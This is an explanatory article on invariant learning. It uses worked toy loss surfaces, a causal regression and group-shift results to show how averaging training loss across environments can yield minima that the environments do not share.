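# How training on pooled environments can settle on a minimum that the environments do not share

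## Environments, pooled training and spurious minima

Training a machine-learning model adjusts its numerical parameters step by step to lower a loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Training data often come from several sources, such as different hospitals or countries, and training usually minimises the average loss over all of them. That average can have a minimum that reflects nothing the sources have in common. A model that settles in such a minimum may do well on its training sources but fail on a new one. This problem matters to research on invariant learning, which tries to train models on whatever stays the same from one source to the next.

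*Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One book has red arrows on its diagrams, and the other has handwritten solutions. A learner who works through both can either follow the arrows and read the solutions, or learn to play chess. Both approaches solve more puzzles from the same two books, but only learning chess helps with a third book. A learner who had only the second book would not have learned to follow arrows, which suggests that the arrows are not part of chess.

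### Environments and features

An environment (often called a "domain") is a source or condition of data collection with its own distribution of inputs and labels, such as a single chess book. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) lists locations, times, measuring circumstances and experimental conditions among the things that can separate environments. In its thought experiment, the environments are two sets of cow photographs, each from a different country. In one country 80% of the cows stand in green pasture, and in the other 90% do. The link between "cow" and "green background" is strong in both countries but varies in strength, while cows have much the same shape in both.

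An invariant feature has the same relation to the label in every environment, as the cow's shape does here. But invariance alone is easy to achieve. A predictor that uses no features is also invariant, as Arjovsky and colleagues point out, but it predicts poorly.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in some training environments but not reliably in new ones. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word a little more broadly, for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. One of its examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there, so its shortcut was the identity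 of the environment.

Geirhos and colleagues also trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions and fell to random guessing when position no longer predicted the class. Nothing in the training data could have shown that shape was the intended rule. A second environment with the stars in other corners would have shown this, provided that someone recorded which environment each picture came from. Researchers commonly shuffle data from different sources together instead. The handwritten digits in the original NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of the popular MNIST version shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. Arjovsky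 and colleagues object that this discards the evidence about what is stable across writers.

### Loss surfaces and the pooled loss

For a model with two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, one can picture the loss as the height of a landscape above the plane of parameter values. This landscape is the loss surface. A simple one is

L(θ₁, θ₂) = ¼(θ₁² − 1)² + 2θ₂².

The gradient is the list of slopes, one per parameter, and it points uphill. Here it is (θ₁³ − θ₁, 4θ₂). The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the surface curves. Its diagonal entries here are 3θ₁² − 1 and 4, and the rest are zero. A local minimum is a point with no lower point in its neighbourhood. The surface has two, at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), where the gradient is zero and both curvatures are positive. The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), but the curvature along θ₁ is −1 there, so the surface slopes down in both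 directions along θ₁ and the point is a saddle. The basin of attraction of a minimum is the set of starting points from which descent ends at it. With small steps, descent ends at (1, 0) from any start with θ₁ above zero and at (−1, 0) from any start with θ₁ below zero.

Now let there be m environments, and let L_e(θ) be the mean loss over the examples from environment e. The pooled loss is the average

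L(θ) = (1/m) Σₑ L_e(θ).

Minimising this average is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a principle that *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) credits to Vapnik. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023), which concerns predictions in intensive care, notes that the average matches ordinary training on the merged data only if every environment supplies equally many examples. If one hospital contributes 9,000 scans and another 1,000, merging the files gives the first hospital nine times the weight. Weighting each scan by the inverse of its hospital's share restores the plain average. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) uses the general form, in which each environment's loss carries its own weight. Changing the weights moves the minima, but the objective is still an average of the environments' losses.

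Gradient descent lowers the pooled loss by repeating one step:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ),

where η, the learning rate, sets the step size and ∇L is the gradient. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so each environment contributes its own push and the update is their mean. Under standard assumptions, Parascandolo and colleagues note, the process converges to a local minimum of the pooled loss with probability one.

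A made-up model of the chess books shows what a step does. Let θ₁ be the weight the model gives to arrows, θ₂ the weight on handwriting and θ₃ the weight on chess, and suppose that a puzzle comes out right when the weights on the cues present in its book add up to 1. The losses on the two books are then

L_A = (1 − θ₁ − θ₃)² and L_B = (1 − θ₂ − θ₃)².

All weights start at zero. Book A's gradient is (−2, 0, −2), book B's is (0, −2, −2), and their average is (−1, −1, −2). With η = 0.1, one step moves the weights to (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) and cuts the pooled loss from 1 to 0.49.

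The weight on arrows has grown even though arrows are useless in book B, because averaging only halves a gradient that comes from one book. Parascandolo and colleagues compare this to a logical OR, since a pattern enters the update if it helps in one environment or in another. Chess helps in both books and got twice the gradient, so averaging favors agreement but doesn't require it. Training converges to (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), with zero loss on both books. On a third book without arrows or notes, only the chess weight contributes to the prediction, and the loss is 1/9.

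That outcome is fairly benign, but it depends on chess being as easy to learn as arrows. Suppose instead that the chess cue enters the model at a tenth of the strength, so that 0.1·θ₃ replaces θ₃ in both losses. The same procedure again reaches zero loss on both books, but now chess supplies about 2% of the answer and the shortcuts supply 98%. The loss on the third book is 0.96, nearly as high as before training. Parascandolo and colleagues make the general point that training stops once the loss is low enough, so a model that has fitted the shortcuts by then will not go on to learn the invariant feature.

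### What the average leaves out

Many different sets of environments have the same pooled loss, because adding any function of θ to one environment's loss and subtracting it from another's leaves the average unchanged. The table gives three pairs of losses in a single parameter, for θ between −1 and 1.

| L_A | L_B | Average | At θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ² + 1 | θ² + 1 | θ² + 1 | Both environments have their minimum |
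| (θ − 1)² | (θ + 1)² | θ² + 1 | A slopes down to the right, B to the left |
| 3θ² + 1 | 1 − θ² | θ² + 1 | A has a minimum, B a maximum |

The pooled gradient is 2θ in every row, so gradient descent follows the same path and stops at the same point. In the top row, the environments share that minimum. In the middle row, the point is a compromise between two environments whose minima are at 1 and −1. In the bottom row, it is an inconsistent extremum, meaning a minimum of one environment's loss and a maximum of another's. Parascandolo and colleagues draw a two-parameter version, in which three different pairs of surfaces have the same arithmetic mean, and conclude that after averaging there is "no way to tell" what the separate surfaces looked like.

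The information that distinguishes the rows is still available just before averaging. In the middle row, the environments' gradients at zero are −2 and +2, so the conflict is visible when they are examined separately. The conflict is harder to detect in the bottom row because both gradients vanish at zero, as they do in the top row, and only the curvatures (6 for A, −2 for B) reveal it.

Average error can also hide large differences between environments. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) compare two hypothetical classifiers. One has an error rate of 0.3 in every environment. The other makes no errors in half of the environments and has an error rate of 0.5, no better than a coin flip, in the rest. ERM picks the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25. They add that a classifier could have the same average if it were always right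 in three quarters of the environments and always wrong in the remaining quarter.

According to *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), ERM is still essentially the best available method when the training and future environments are random draws from one population, average error is what matters, and nothing else is known about the data. The same work adds that ERM was never meant for distributions that differ from the training data. *Weighted Risk Invariance* notes that ERM sometimes generalises to new environments anyway, for reasons that are not well understood. The case against averaging therefore applies when new environments break the old shortcuts, or when users care about the worst environment and not only the mean.

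### Two meanings of "spurious minimum"

In optimisation theory, a spurious minimum is a local minimum that is not global, where descent gets stuck although a lower point exists. Safran and Shamir (2017) used the phrase this way in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They trained a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same form, a task on which zero loss is possible, and proved with computer assistance that non-global minima exist for networks of 6 to 20 neurons. Giving the student extra neurons made these minima much rarer. The phrase is still used this way. In *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026) simulated 10,000 training runs with a 17-neuron teacher. Students of equal size often got stuck at one of a few discrete loss levels, while the final losses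 of students with two extra neurons clustered near zero. Extra width does not always help, however. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a three-neuron teacher for which such minima remain however wide the student becomes.

In this section, a spurious minimum is a minimum of the pooled loss that the environments do not share, regardless of how high or low the loss is there. The student–teacher results above all concern a single data distribution, so they do not address whether environments share a minimum. In the landscape that Parascandolo and colleagues draw to motivate their work, the unshared minimum has a pooled loss of exactly zero. It is therefore a global minimum and would not count as spurious in optimisation theory. Wider networks and better optimisers help descent reach a lower loss, so they do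 not help a model at such a point, where the loss is already as low as it can be.

The chess model has minima of this kind. In its original version, the weights (1, 1, 0) give zero pooled loss without using any chess, because arrows solve book A and handwriting solves book B. Parascandolo and colleagues call such solutions "patchwork". The weights (0, 0, 1) also give zero loss, but use only chess to solve both books.

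The meaning of a "shared" minimum is not obvious. Low loss in every environment is not enough, since (1, 1, 0) has that. Requiring the environments' loss surfaces to have the same shape around the point would exclude even the good solution, (0, 0, 1), where the loss on book B changes with the weight on handwriting and the loss on book A does not. Comparing surfaces is a proxy for checking whether the low loss comes from a shared feature, and the parameters may not show that directly.

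The question is when a minimum of the average loss reflects no feature that the environments share, and whether training can avoid such a minimum. The proposed remedies, from gradient masks to penalties such as invariant risk minimisation (IRM), all make some use of the environments' separate losses before averaging them. There may be a limit to what any of these remedies can do. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems in which exhaustive search can identify the invariant feature from a moderate amount of data, but, if a standard kind of hardness assumption about sparse recovery holds, no algorithm with a practical running time can find it.

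## When averaging loss surfaces creates a minimum

The pooled loss has a minimum wherever no small step lowers the average loss across environments. This condition applies only to the average, so it can hold even when the environments have little in common. A minimum in one environment's loss may outweigh a maximum in another's, valleys from different environments may cross, or opposite slopes may cancel.

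### Conditions on gradients and curvatures

Take a point θ* and a small step δ away from it. If the losses are smooth, a second-order expansion gives the change in the pooled loss:

L(θ* + δ) − L(θ*) ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the mean of the environments' gradients at θ* and H is the mean of their Hessians. If g is not zero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss, so a minimum requires the gradients to sum to zero. The second term then decides. If H is positive definite, meaning that δᵀHδ is positive for every nonzero δ, the pooled loss rises in every direction and θ* is a local minimum. The two conditions are

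Σₑ ∇Lₑ(θ*) = 0 and (1/m) Σₑ ∇²Lₑ(θ*) positive definite.

Together, the two conditions are sufficient for a minimum. The gradient condition is also necessary, but the curvature condition is not. For example, θ⁴ has a minimum at zero, where its curvature is zero. A minimum only rules out negative curvature in H. This matters for neural networks. *Fit without fear* (2021) argues that convexity, even local convexity, cannot be the basis for analysing models with more parameters than they need to fit their data. The minima of such models tend to form connected valleys. The *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) illustrates a surface of this type, whose lowest points form a curve. The surface is level along the curve, so its Hessian is not positive definite there, and the curvature condition misses these minima.

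Neither condition requires any environment to have a minimum at θ*, or anywhere else. Let L_A = e^θ and L_B = e^(−θ). L_A keeps falling as θ decreases and L_B keeps falling as θ increases, so neither has a minimum. Their average has one at θ = 0, where the gradients, 1 and −1, cancel and both curvatures are 1.

The table lists the three ways in which a pooled minimum can arise without the environments having the same well.

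| Kind | Each environment's gradient at the minimum | Each environment's curvature there |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Zero in the exact case | Positive in one, negative in another |
| Crossing valleys | Zero | Zero along that environment's own valley, positive across it |
| Compromise | Nonzero, but the gradients cancel | Usually positive in all |

### Domination

Near θ = 0, let L_A = 8θ² and L_B = 1 − 2θ². Environment A has a well with curvature 16, and environment B has a hill with curvature −4. The average is 3θ² + ½, which has curvature 6 and a minimum at θ = 0. This is the inconsistent extremum from the previous section with a steeper well.

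Gradient descent on the pooled loss climbs B's hill because A's gradient is larger at every point. At θ = 0.1 the gradients are 1.6 and −0.4, with a mean of 0.6, so a step with learning rate 0.1 moves θ to 0.04. Descent on B alone would have moved it to 0.14. The pooled run ends at the top of B's hill, which descent on B alone would leave after any small disturbance.

The average can have a minimum at a point where most environments have a maximum. With one copy of A and k copies of B, the mean curvature there is (16 − 4k)/(k + 1). With three copies of B it is 1, so the average still has a minimum. With four copies the average is flat, and with five it has a maximum. If A has weight w and B has weight 1 − w, the curvature is 20w − 4, so the minimum exists whenever A has more than a fifth of the total weight. When data from two hospitals are merged, the relative number of scans could therefore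 determine whether the minimum exists.

*SAND-mask* (Shahtalebi, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2021) draws a two-parameter landscape of this kind. At the lower left, environment A has a minimum and environment B has a shallow maximum. A's minimum is deep enough that the average also has a local minimum there. Both environments have a small, shallow minimum at the upper right, so descent on the average can end either at this shared minimum or at the lower-left one, which exists only because A outweighs B. More generally, the paper argues that environments with dominant features can bias an average of Hessians. The two-bump landscape is an explicit version of such a pair of environments and allows exact calculations.

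With more than one parameter, each environment can dominate in a different direction. Consider

L_A = ½(3θ₁² − θ₂²) and L_B = ½(3θ₂² − θ₁²).

Both losses have a saddle at the origin. A's loss falls along θ₂, and B's falls along θ₁. Their average is ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), which has a minimum at the origin that neither environment has. (Adding a constant to each loss keeps it positive near the origin without changing anything else.)

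These examples put the well and the hill at exactly the same point, which would be a coincidence in real data. Suppose B's hilltop is a distance d to the right, so that L_B = 1 − 2(θ − d)². The pooled minimum moves to −d/3, away from the hill, and the mean curvature is still 6. The gradients at this minimum are now −16d/3 in A and +16d/3 in B, or about −0.53 and +0.53 for d = 0.1. In practice, domination will usually come with opposing gradients as well as negative curvature in one environment. Comparing gradients at the minimum fails to detect domination only when the well and the hill are perfectly aligned.

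### Crossing valleys

A pooled minimum can also arise where every environment's loss is as low as it can be. Let

L_A = ½θ₁² and L_B = ½θ₂².

A's loss does not depend on θ₂, so every point on the line θ₁ = 0 is a minimum. B's minima likewise form the line θ₂ = 0. The average loss, ¼(θ₁² + θ₂²), has a single minimum where the two lines cross. Its Hessian, diag(½, ½), is positive definite, although the Hessians of A and B, diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), are only positive semidefinite.

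From a start at (1, 1), descent on A alone ends at (0, 1) and descent on B alone ends at (1, 0). Pooled descent ends at (0, 0), which is a minimum for both environments, although descent on either environment alone would not have reached it from that start. The gradients at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. They are at right angles, so they do not conflict, and averaging keeps both. Parascandolo and colleagues make the same observation about a point in their landscape.

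Crossing always happens when the environments' losses have a minimiser in common. Cortild, Ketels and colleagues (2025), in *Bias-Optimal Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that if some point minimises every loss in a family, then the points that minimise the average are exactly those that minimise every member. At a common minimiser, the average loss equals the average of the individual minimum values, which is the lowest it can be. Any other point with the same average must also reach every individual minimum, because no loss can go below its own minimum to make up for an excess elsewhere. The argument does not need convexity, so it applies to curved valleys as well as straight ones.

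The chess model from the previous section has this structure. Book A's valley is the plane θ₁ + θ₃ = 1, and book B's is the plane θ₂ + θ₃ = 1. They meet in a line that contains both the patchwork solution, (1, 1, 0), and the chess-only solution, (0, 0, 1).

Parascandolo and colleagues give an example with an actual network, which has two sigmoid neurons (units whose output climbs smoothly from 0 to 1). Its output is

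f(x) = θ₅σ(θ₁x + θ₂) + θ₆σ(θ₃x + θ₄),

and its target is a function that climbs from 0 to 1 and then to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1. Environment A supplies inputs below 0.5, and environment B supplies the rest. The weights (100, −50, 100, −75, 1, 1) fit both environments fairly well, with one neuron for each step of the staircase. The second neuron switches on at x = 0.75, so it is practically silent throughout environment A. Changing θ₆ from 1 to −0.5 leaves A's loss almost unchanged, but the output for x above 0.8 drops from 2 to 0.5, and B's loss rises sharply. A's loss therefore has a near-flat valley along θ₆, and only B's data select a point on it. Parascandolo and colleagues would not expect such a solution to generalise to new environments.

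However, valleys also cross when pooling works as it should. Suppose that Y = 2X₁ + 3X₂ in every environment, but X₂ is always zero in environment A and X₁ is always zero in environment B. If the inputs that do vary have mean 0 and variance 1, a model with weights (θ₁, θ₂) has an expected squared error of (θ₁ − 2)² in A and (θ₂ − 3)² in B. The valleys cross at the true weights, (2, 3), while data from either environment alone would determine only one of them.

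If the chess weight in the chess model is fixed at zero, the losses are (1 − θ₁)² and (1 − θ₂)², and their valleys cross at the patchwork solution (1, 1). These surfaces differ from the earlier pair only in where the valleys cross. Parascandolo and colleagues propose an inconsistency score that compares environments over the region where one environment's loss is nearly the same as at the minimum. The score is infinite for both pairs, because each loss is flat in a direction where the other rises without limit. We can tell from the shape of the surfaces that neither environment determines the solution by itself, but not whether the pieces the environments contribute belong to one rule or to several shortcuts.

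### Compromise

The most common cause of an unshared minimum is that the environments have different best parameters. At the pooled minimum, the gradients of their losses are then nonzero but cancel out. If there is only one parameter and each loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum, the pooled minimum lies between the smallest and largest of the environments' best values, because outside that range all the slopes have the same sign.

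With two parameters this is no longer true. Kuwaranancharoen and Sundaram (2023), in *The Minimizer of the Sum of Two Strongly Convex Functions*, give the counterexample

f₁ = x² − xy + ½y² and f₂ = x² + xy + ½y² − 4x − 2y.

Suppose two environments have the losses x² − xy + y²/2 and (x − 2)² + (x − 2)y + y²/2, with minima at (0, 0) and (2, 0). Their sum, 2x² + y² − 4x − 2y + 4, has its minimum at (1, 1), where the two gradients, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), cancel. Minimizing either loss alone gives y = 0, but minimizing the sum gives y = 1. The point (1, 1) is a better compromise than the midpoint (1, 0) because each loss is 0.5 above its minimum there, compared with 1 at the midpoint. Pooling can therefore give a parameter a value outside the range that the environments would give it separately.

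For quadratic losses with Hessians H_e and minima θ_e, setting the summed gradient to zero gives

θ* = (Σₑ Hₑ)⁻¹ Σₑ Hₑθₑ,

provided that the summed Hessian is invertible. This is an average weighted by curvature, so an environment whose loss rises more steeply has more influence on the result.

A small regression shows how a compromise can put most of the weight on a shortcut. It comes from Arjovsky and colleagues, who generate the data in three steps:

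- X₁ is Gaussian with variance s.
- Y is X₁ plus independent noise of variance s.
- X₂ is Y plus independent noise of variance 1.

X₁ causes the label Y, which causes X₂. Only s differs between the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues use s = 10 and s = 20, but s = 1 and s = 4 make the numbers simpler.

The model predicts aX₁ + bX₂. Writing N for the noise in Y and M for the noise in X₂, its error is

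Y − aX₁ − bX₂ = (1 − a − b)X₁ + (1 − b)N − bM.

The three terms are independent, so the risk (the expected squared error) is the sum of their variances:

R_s(a, b) = s(1 − a − b)² + s(1 − b)² + b².

The first term disappears when a + b = 1. The other two pull b in opposite directions. X₂ contains information about N that X₁ lacks, which favours a large b, but it also adds the noise M, which favours a small one. The best weights are

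a = 1/(s + 1) and b = s/(s + 1),

as Arjovsky and colleagues also find. For s = 1 they are (0.5, 0.5), and for s = 4 they are (0.2, 0.8). A noisier label makes its downstream effect relatively more useful.

The risk is linear in s, so averaging R₁ and R₄ gives R₂.₅. The pooled solution, a = 2/7 and b = 5/7, is therefore the best one for a single environment with s = 2.5. The table compares it with the alternatives. In the last column, s = 1 again, but the shortcut has changed sign, so X₂ = −Y + noise.

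| Weights (a, b) | Risk, s = 1 | Risk, s = 4 | Average of the two | Risk after X₂ changes sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), best for s = 1 | 0.500 | 1.250 | 0.875 | 3.50 |
| (0.2, 0.8), best for s = 4 | 0.680 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 6.44 |
| (0.286, 0.714), pooled | 0.592 | 0.837 | 0.714 | 5.49 |
| (1, 0), invariant | 1.000 | 4.000 | 2.500 | 1.00 |

The pooled weights are optimal in neither training environment. The slope of the risk along b is +6/7 for s = 1 and −6/7 for s = 4, while the slope along a is zero in both. In the new environment, the pooled model has a risk of 5.49, which is worse than the risk of 2 from always predicting zero.

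The invariant predictor gives X₂ zero weight and uses only the relation between X₁ and Y, which has a coefficient of 1 in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this is the only predictor whose risk stays finite over all the changes to X₁ and X₂ that they allow. They try to find it from the training environments alone, using the IRM objective.

This failure does not involve a local trap. The Hessian of R_s is

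2 × [[s, s], [s, 2s + 1]],

which is positive definite for every positive s. The pooled loss is a single bowl, and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate reaches its bottom from any start. The risks are also exact expectations, so more data from the same two environments would not help. The objective itself has its minimum in the wrong place.

Changing the weights on the environments would not help either. Any weighted average of R₁ and R₄ is R_s for some s between 1 and 4, so b always lies between 0.5 and 0.8. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a related result, that solutions which minimise the worst environment's risk are stationary points of some weighted average of the risks. With the variances they use, the pooled average is R₁₅, whose solution puts even more weight on the shortcut, with a = 0.0625 and b = 0.9375.

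Conflict between environments explains only part of the problem. At the invariant weights (1, 0), the slope along b is −2 in one environment and −8 in the other, so both losses fall as the model begins to use X₂. The two losses differ in how far b must move to reach the minimum. Averaging them sets the final value of b, but a model trained on either environment alone would also have used the shortcut.

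Whether the pooled solution counts as a failure depends on what changes in new environments. Suppose X₂ is still Y plus noise, but the noise now has variance v. The pooled model's risk is then (4s + 25v)/49, which is below the invariant model's risk of s as long as v is less than 1.8s. For s = 1, the noise in the shortcut could grow by almost 80% before the invariant model became the better choice. The invariant model, (1, 0), is therefore preferable only under larger changes, such as the reversal in the table.

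### Minima with zero pooled loss

A pooled loss of zero rules out two of the three kinds of pooled minimum. Common losses such as squared error and cross-entropy cannot be negative, so if their average across environments is zero, each environment's loss is also zero, its lowest possible value. The point cannot be on a hill in any environment, because the loss would have to fall below zero nearby. It cannot be a compromise either, because a nonzero gradient in any environment would also mean a lower loss a short step away. It must therefore be a minimum that all the environments share, possibly one where valleys cross.

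This distinguishes two landscapes that look alike. In Parascandolo and colleagues' landscape, the pooled loss is zero at the unshared minimum, so by the argument above, that point cannot be a hilltop for either environment. They regard the minimum as inconsistent because descent from the same starts on either environment alone never finds it. Shahtalebi and colleagues were inspired by that example, but their landscape has a maximum of B where A has a minimum. If their surfaces represent ordinary non-negative losses, the pooled loss at that point must be above zero. A model that fits its training data perfectly can therefore be at the first kind of minimum but not the second.

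The argument also works when the minimum losses are not zero. *The Power of Interpolation* (2017) points out that subtracting from each loss its value at a common minimiser makes all the new losses zero there. More generally, the result of Cortild and colleagues implies that the minimum of the pooled loss equals the average of the environments' separate minimum values whenever the environments share a minimiser. If they share none, the pooled minimum must be higher, because at least one loss there exceeds its own minimum. In the regression, the separate minima are 0.5 and 0.8, which average 0.65, and the pooled minimum is 0.714. The gap of 0.064 is the extra average loss from fitting both environments with a single solution. For crossing valleys the gap is zero. Computing the gap for a neural network would require the global minimum for each environment, which training is not guaranteed to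 find.

Trained networks often come close to zero loss without reaching it, and cross-entropy never reaches zero with finite weights. The argument then weakens gradually. Let K bound how fast each environment's gradient can change. A standard inequality, which the *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* proves, implies for non-negative losses that

‖∇Lₑ‖² ≤ 2K·Lₑ.

Cortild and colleagues show that the squared gradient at the pooled minimum, averaged over environments, is at most 2K times the pooled loss. So as the pooled loss approaches zero, the opposing gradients at a compromise minimum must also approach zero. But the bound can be very loose. In the regression, the mean squared gradient is 0.73 and the bound is about 32.

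A similar calculation limits how sharply an environment's loss can curve downward. If the loss has curvature −c in some direction, and this curvature changes by at most M per unit of distance, then moving a distance t in that direction, or in the opposite one if the slope is uphill, lowers the loss by at least ½ct² − Mt³/6. This bound is largest at t = 2c/M, where it equals 2c³/(3M²). The loss cannot go below zero, so it must have started at least that high. With two environments, M = 1 and a pooled loss of 0.01, each environment's loss is at most 0.02, and c can be as large as 0.31. If the pooled loss falls to 0.0001, c can still be 0.067. The largest possible c shrinks only with the cube root of the loss, so an environment's loss can still curve slightly downward when the training loss is small.

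*Localize, Restart, Accelerate* (2026) notes that modern models with many parameters often "interpolate", meaning that a single setting of the parameters minimises the loss on every example. Such a setting also minimises the loss of every environment, however one divides the examples. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, examined the consequences on two image datasets and one text dataset, each divided into groups by label and shortcut, for example waterbirds photographed against land. Ordinary ERM reached at least 99.9% training accuracy on even the worst group in all three datasets. On test data, however, accuracy on the worst group was 60.0% for the bird images (97.3% on average), 41.1% for celebrity faces (94.8%) and 65.7% for pairs of sentences (82.5%).

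These networks reached near-perfect training accuracy and near-zero training loss, which left almost no room for domination or compromise on the training surfaces. Their failures are compatible with crossing valleys, in which the network uses the background to fit most examples and fits the few exceptions some other way. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed waterbirds on land, so the networks could have memorised them. But Sagawa and colleagues measured accuracy and loss, not curvature, so their results do not establish the shape of the surfaces.

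When a strong penalty on large weights kept the same networks from fitting everything, average training accuracy was still 97.6% on the birds and 95.7% on the faces, but accuracy on the worst training group fell to 35.7% and 40.4%. The networks now lost accuracy on a small group in order to do better on the rest, as a compromise or domination would predict. Regularisation is supposed to improve generalisation, but here it brought back the conflict that perfect fitting had removed.

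The zero-loss argument also applies only to training-loss surfaces. An environment's loss can be zero on its training sample but high on fresh data at the same point, and the fresh-data surface can have a hill there. Sagawa and colleagues' networks had this gap between training and test performance on the rare groups.

Zero loss in every environment does not make a solution invariant either. The patchwork weights in the chess model are one example. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in a simple setting, every learning rule that interpolates the training data violates the invariance properties it studies. The paper also gives an algorithm that provably learns an invariant classifier in the same setting, one that does not fit the training data perfectly.

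## The toy landscapes

Two papers on invariant learning each draw a pair of loss surfaces to show how averaging across environments can lead gradient descent to a minimum that the environments do not share. Both drawings have two parameters, two environments, one shared minimum and one unshared minimum. The unshared minimum arises where valleys cross in Parascandolo and colleagues' drawing, and because one environment dominates the other in Shahtalebi and colleagues'. The shared minimum is at the lower left in Parascandolo and colleagues' drawing and at the upper right in Shahtalebi and colleagues'.

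### Two minima with zero loss

Parascandolo and colleagues imagine a "fictional dataset" of two observations, each treated as an environment. The pooled loss surface has minima at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.8, 0.8). The loss is zero at both, so the starting point determines which one gradient descent reaches. From the same starting points, descent on either observation's loss alone can reach (−0.5, −0.5) but has zero probability of reaching (0.8, 0.8).

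That zero may seem odd, because a point with zero pooled loss must be a minimum for both environments. A pair of formulas with the same two minima shows how it comes about. (They are simpler than the surfaces in the published figure.) Let r² = (θ₁ + 0.5)² + (θ₂ + 0.5)² be the squared distance from the lower-left minimum, and let

L_A = (θ₁ − 0.8)²·r² and L_B = (θ₂ − 0.8)²·r².

L_A and L_B are both zero at the lower-left minimum. L_A is also zero along the vertical line θ₁ = 0.8, and L_B is also zero along the horizontal line θ₂ = 0.8. The lines cross at (0.8, 0.8). From a start at (1, 1), descent on A alone ends at about (0.8, 0.99) and descent on B alone ends at about (0.99, 0.8), while pooled descent goes straight to the crossing. Descent on A alone could stop exactly at (0.8, 0.8) only from starts on one particular curve, and a random start has zero probability of being on it.

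The average of these two losses is half the squared distance to one minimum times the squared distance to the other. Swapping the minima leaves this average unchanged, so they have the same loss, the same curvature (3.38 in every direction) and mirror-image basins on either side of the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.3. The minimum that the environments share therefore cannot be identified from the pooled surface, but it can be identified from the separate Hessians. At the shared minimum, in the lower left, both environments have curvature 3.38 in every direction. At the upper right, A has curvature 6.76 along θ₁ and none along θ₂, and B has the reverse.

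Training on each environment alone is a strict test, though. In the earlier regression where each environment varies only one input, the true weights (2, 3) would fail it too, because gradient descent on either environment leaves one weight at its initial value.

### The two-bump landscape

An explicit version of Shahtalebi and colleagues' drawing, in which A's deep well outweighs B's low hill at the lower left, needs only one ingredient, a round bump:

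g(z) = exp(−|z|²/2w²), with w = 0.5.

The bump has height 1 at its centre and falls to 0.14 at a distance of 1. Put the shared minimum at s = (1, 1) and the unshared one at u = (−1, −1), and let

L_A = 4 − g(θ − s) − 4g(θ − u)

L_B = 4 − g(θ − s) + g(θ − u).

Each bump has a height of only about one ten-millionth at the other's centre, so the values below ignore the overlap.

| Point | L_A | L_B | Average | Curvature in A | Curvature in B | Curvature of the average |
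|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s, shared | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| u, unshared | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 16 | −4 | 6 |
| Far from both | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The curvatures at u are the same as in the previous section's one-parameter example of domination, but here descent could reach a better point, s, where neither loss exceeds 3. The global minimum of the average loss is u, which is also the highest point on B's surface. A model at u fits A perfectly but does worse on B than a model far out on the plain, which has learned nothing about either environment.

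### Does ERM have to fail here?

Shahtalebi and colleagues say that in their landscape ERM "will definitely fail" to identify the invariant features. In the two-bump version, this is true if ERM means finding the exact global minimum of the average. But gradient descent only finds a local minimum, and it can still reach the one at s. Both environments have the same dip there, so averaging leaves its depth unchanged.

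The outcome depends on the start, and the basins have a simple boundary. The pooled loss is

L = 4 − g(θ − s) − 1.5g(θ − u),

so descent pulls θ towards both points at once. The ratio of the two bumps is exp(8(θ₁ + θ₂)), which is constant along any line where θ₁ + θ₂ is constant. On the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.058, the pulls towards s and u cancel in the direction that joins the two points, and they do so along its whole length. Descent with small steps never crosses this line. Starts above it end at s, and starts below it end at u.

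When starting points are spread evenly over the square from −2 to 2 in each parameter, 51.4% of runs end at u and 48.6% at s. These figures assume unlimited time. Near the corners (2, −2) and (−2, 2), the surface is so flat that a real run would hardly move.

Runs that start near zero, which is closer to the usual practice for networks, do worse. At the origin, the slope along each parameter is 0.22 in A and −0.15 in B. The mean is 0.04, so descent first moves towards u. If each parameter's starting value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, about 66% of runs end at u.

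So a single run of descent may succeed, but choosing among runs by their pooled loss makes failure very likely. Someone who trains from ten random starts in the square and keeps the run with the lowest pooled loss will end up with u unless all ten runs end at s, which happens less than once in a thousand tries. More careful optimisation makes the result worse here, because the pooled loss is lower at u, the wrong minimum.

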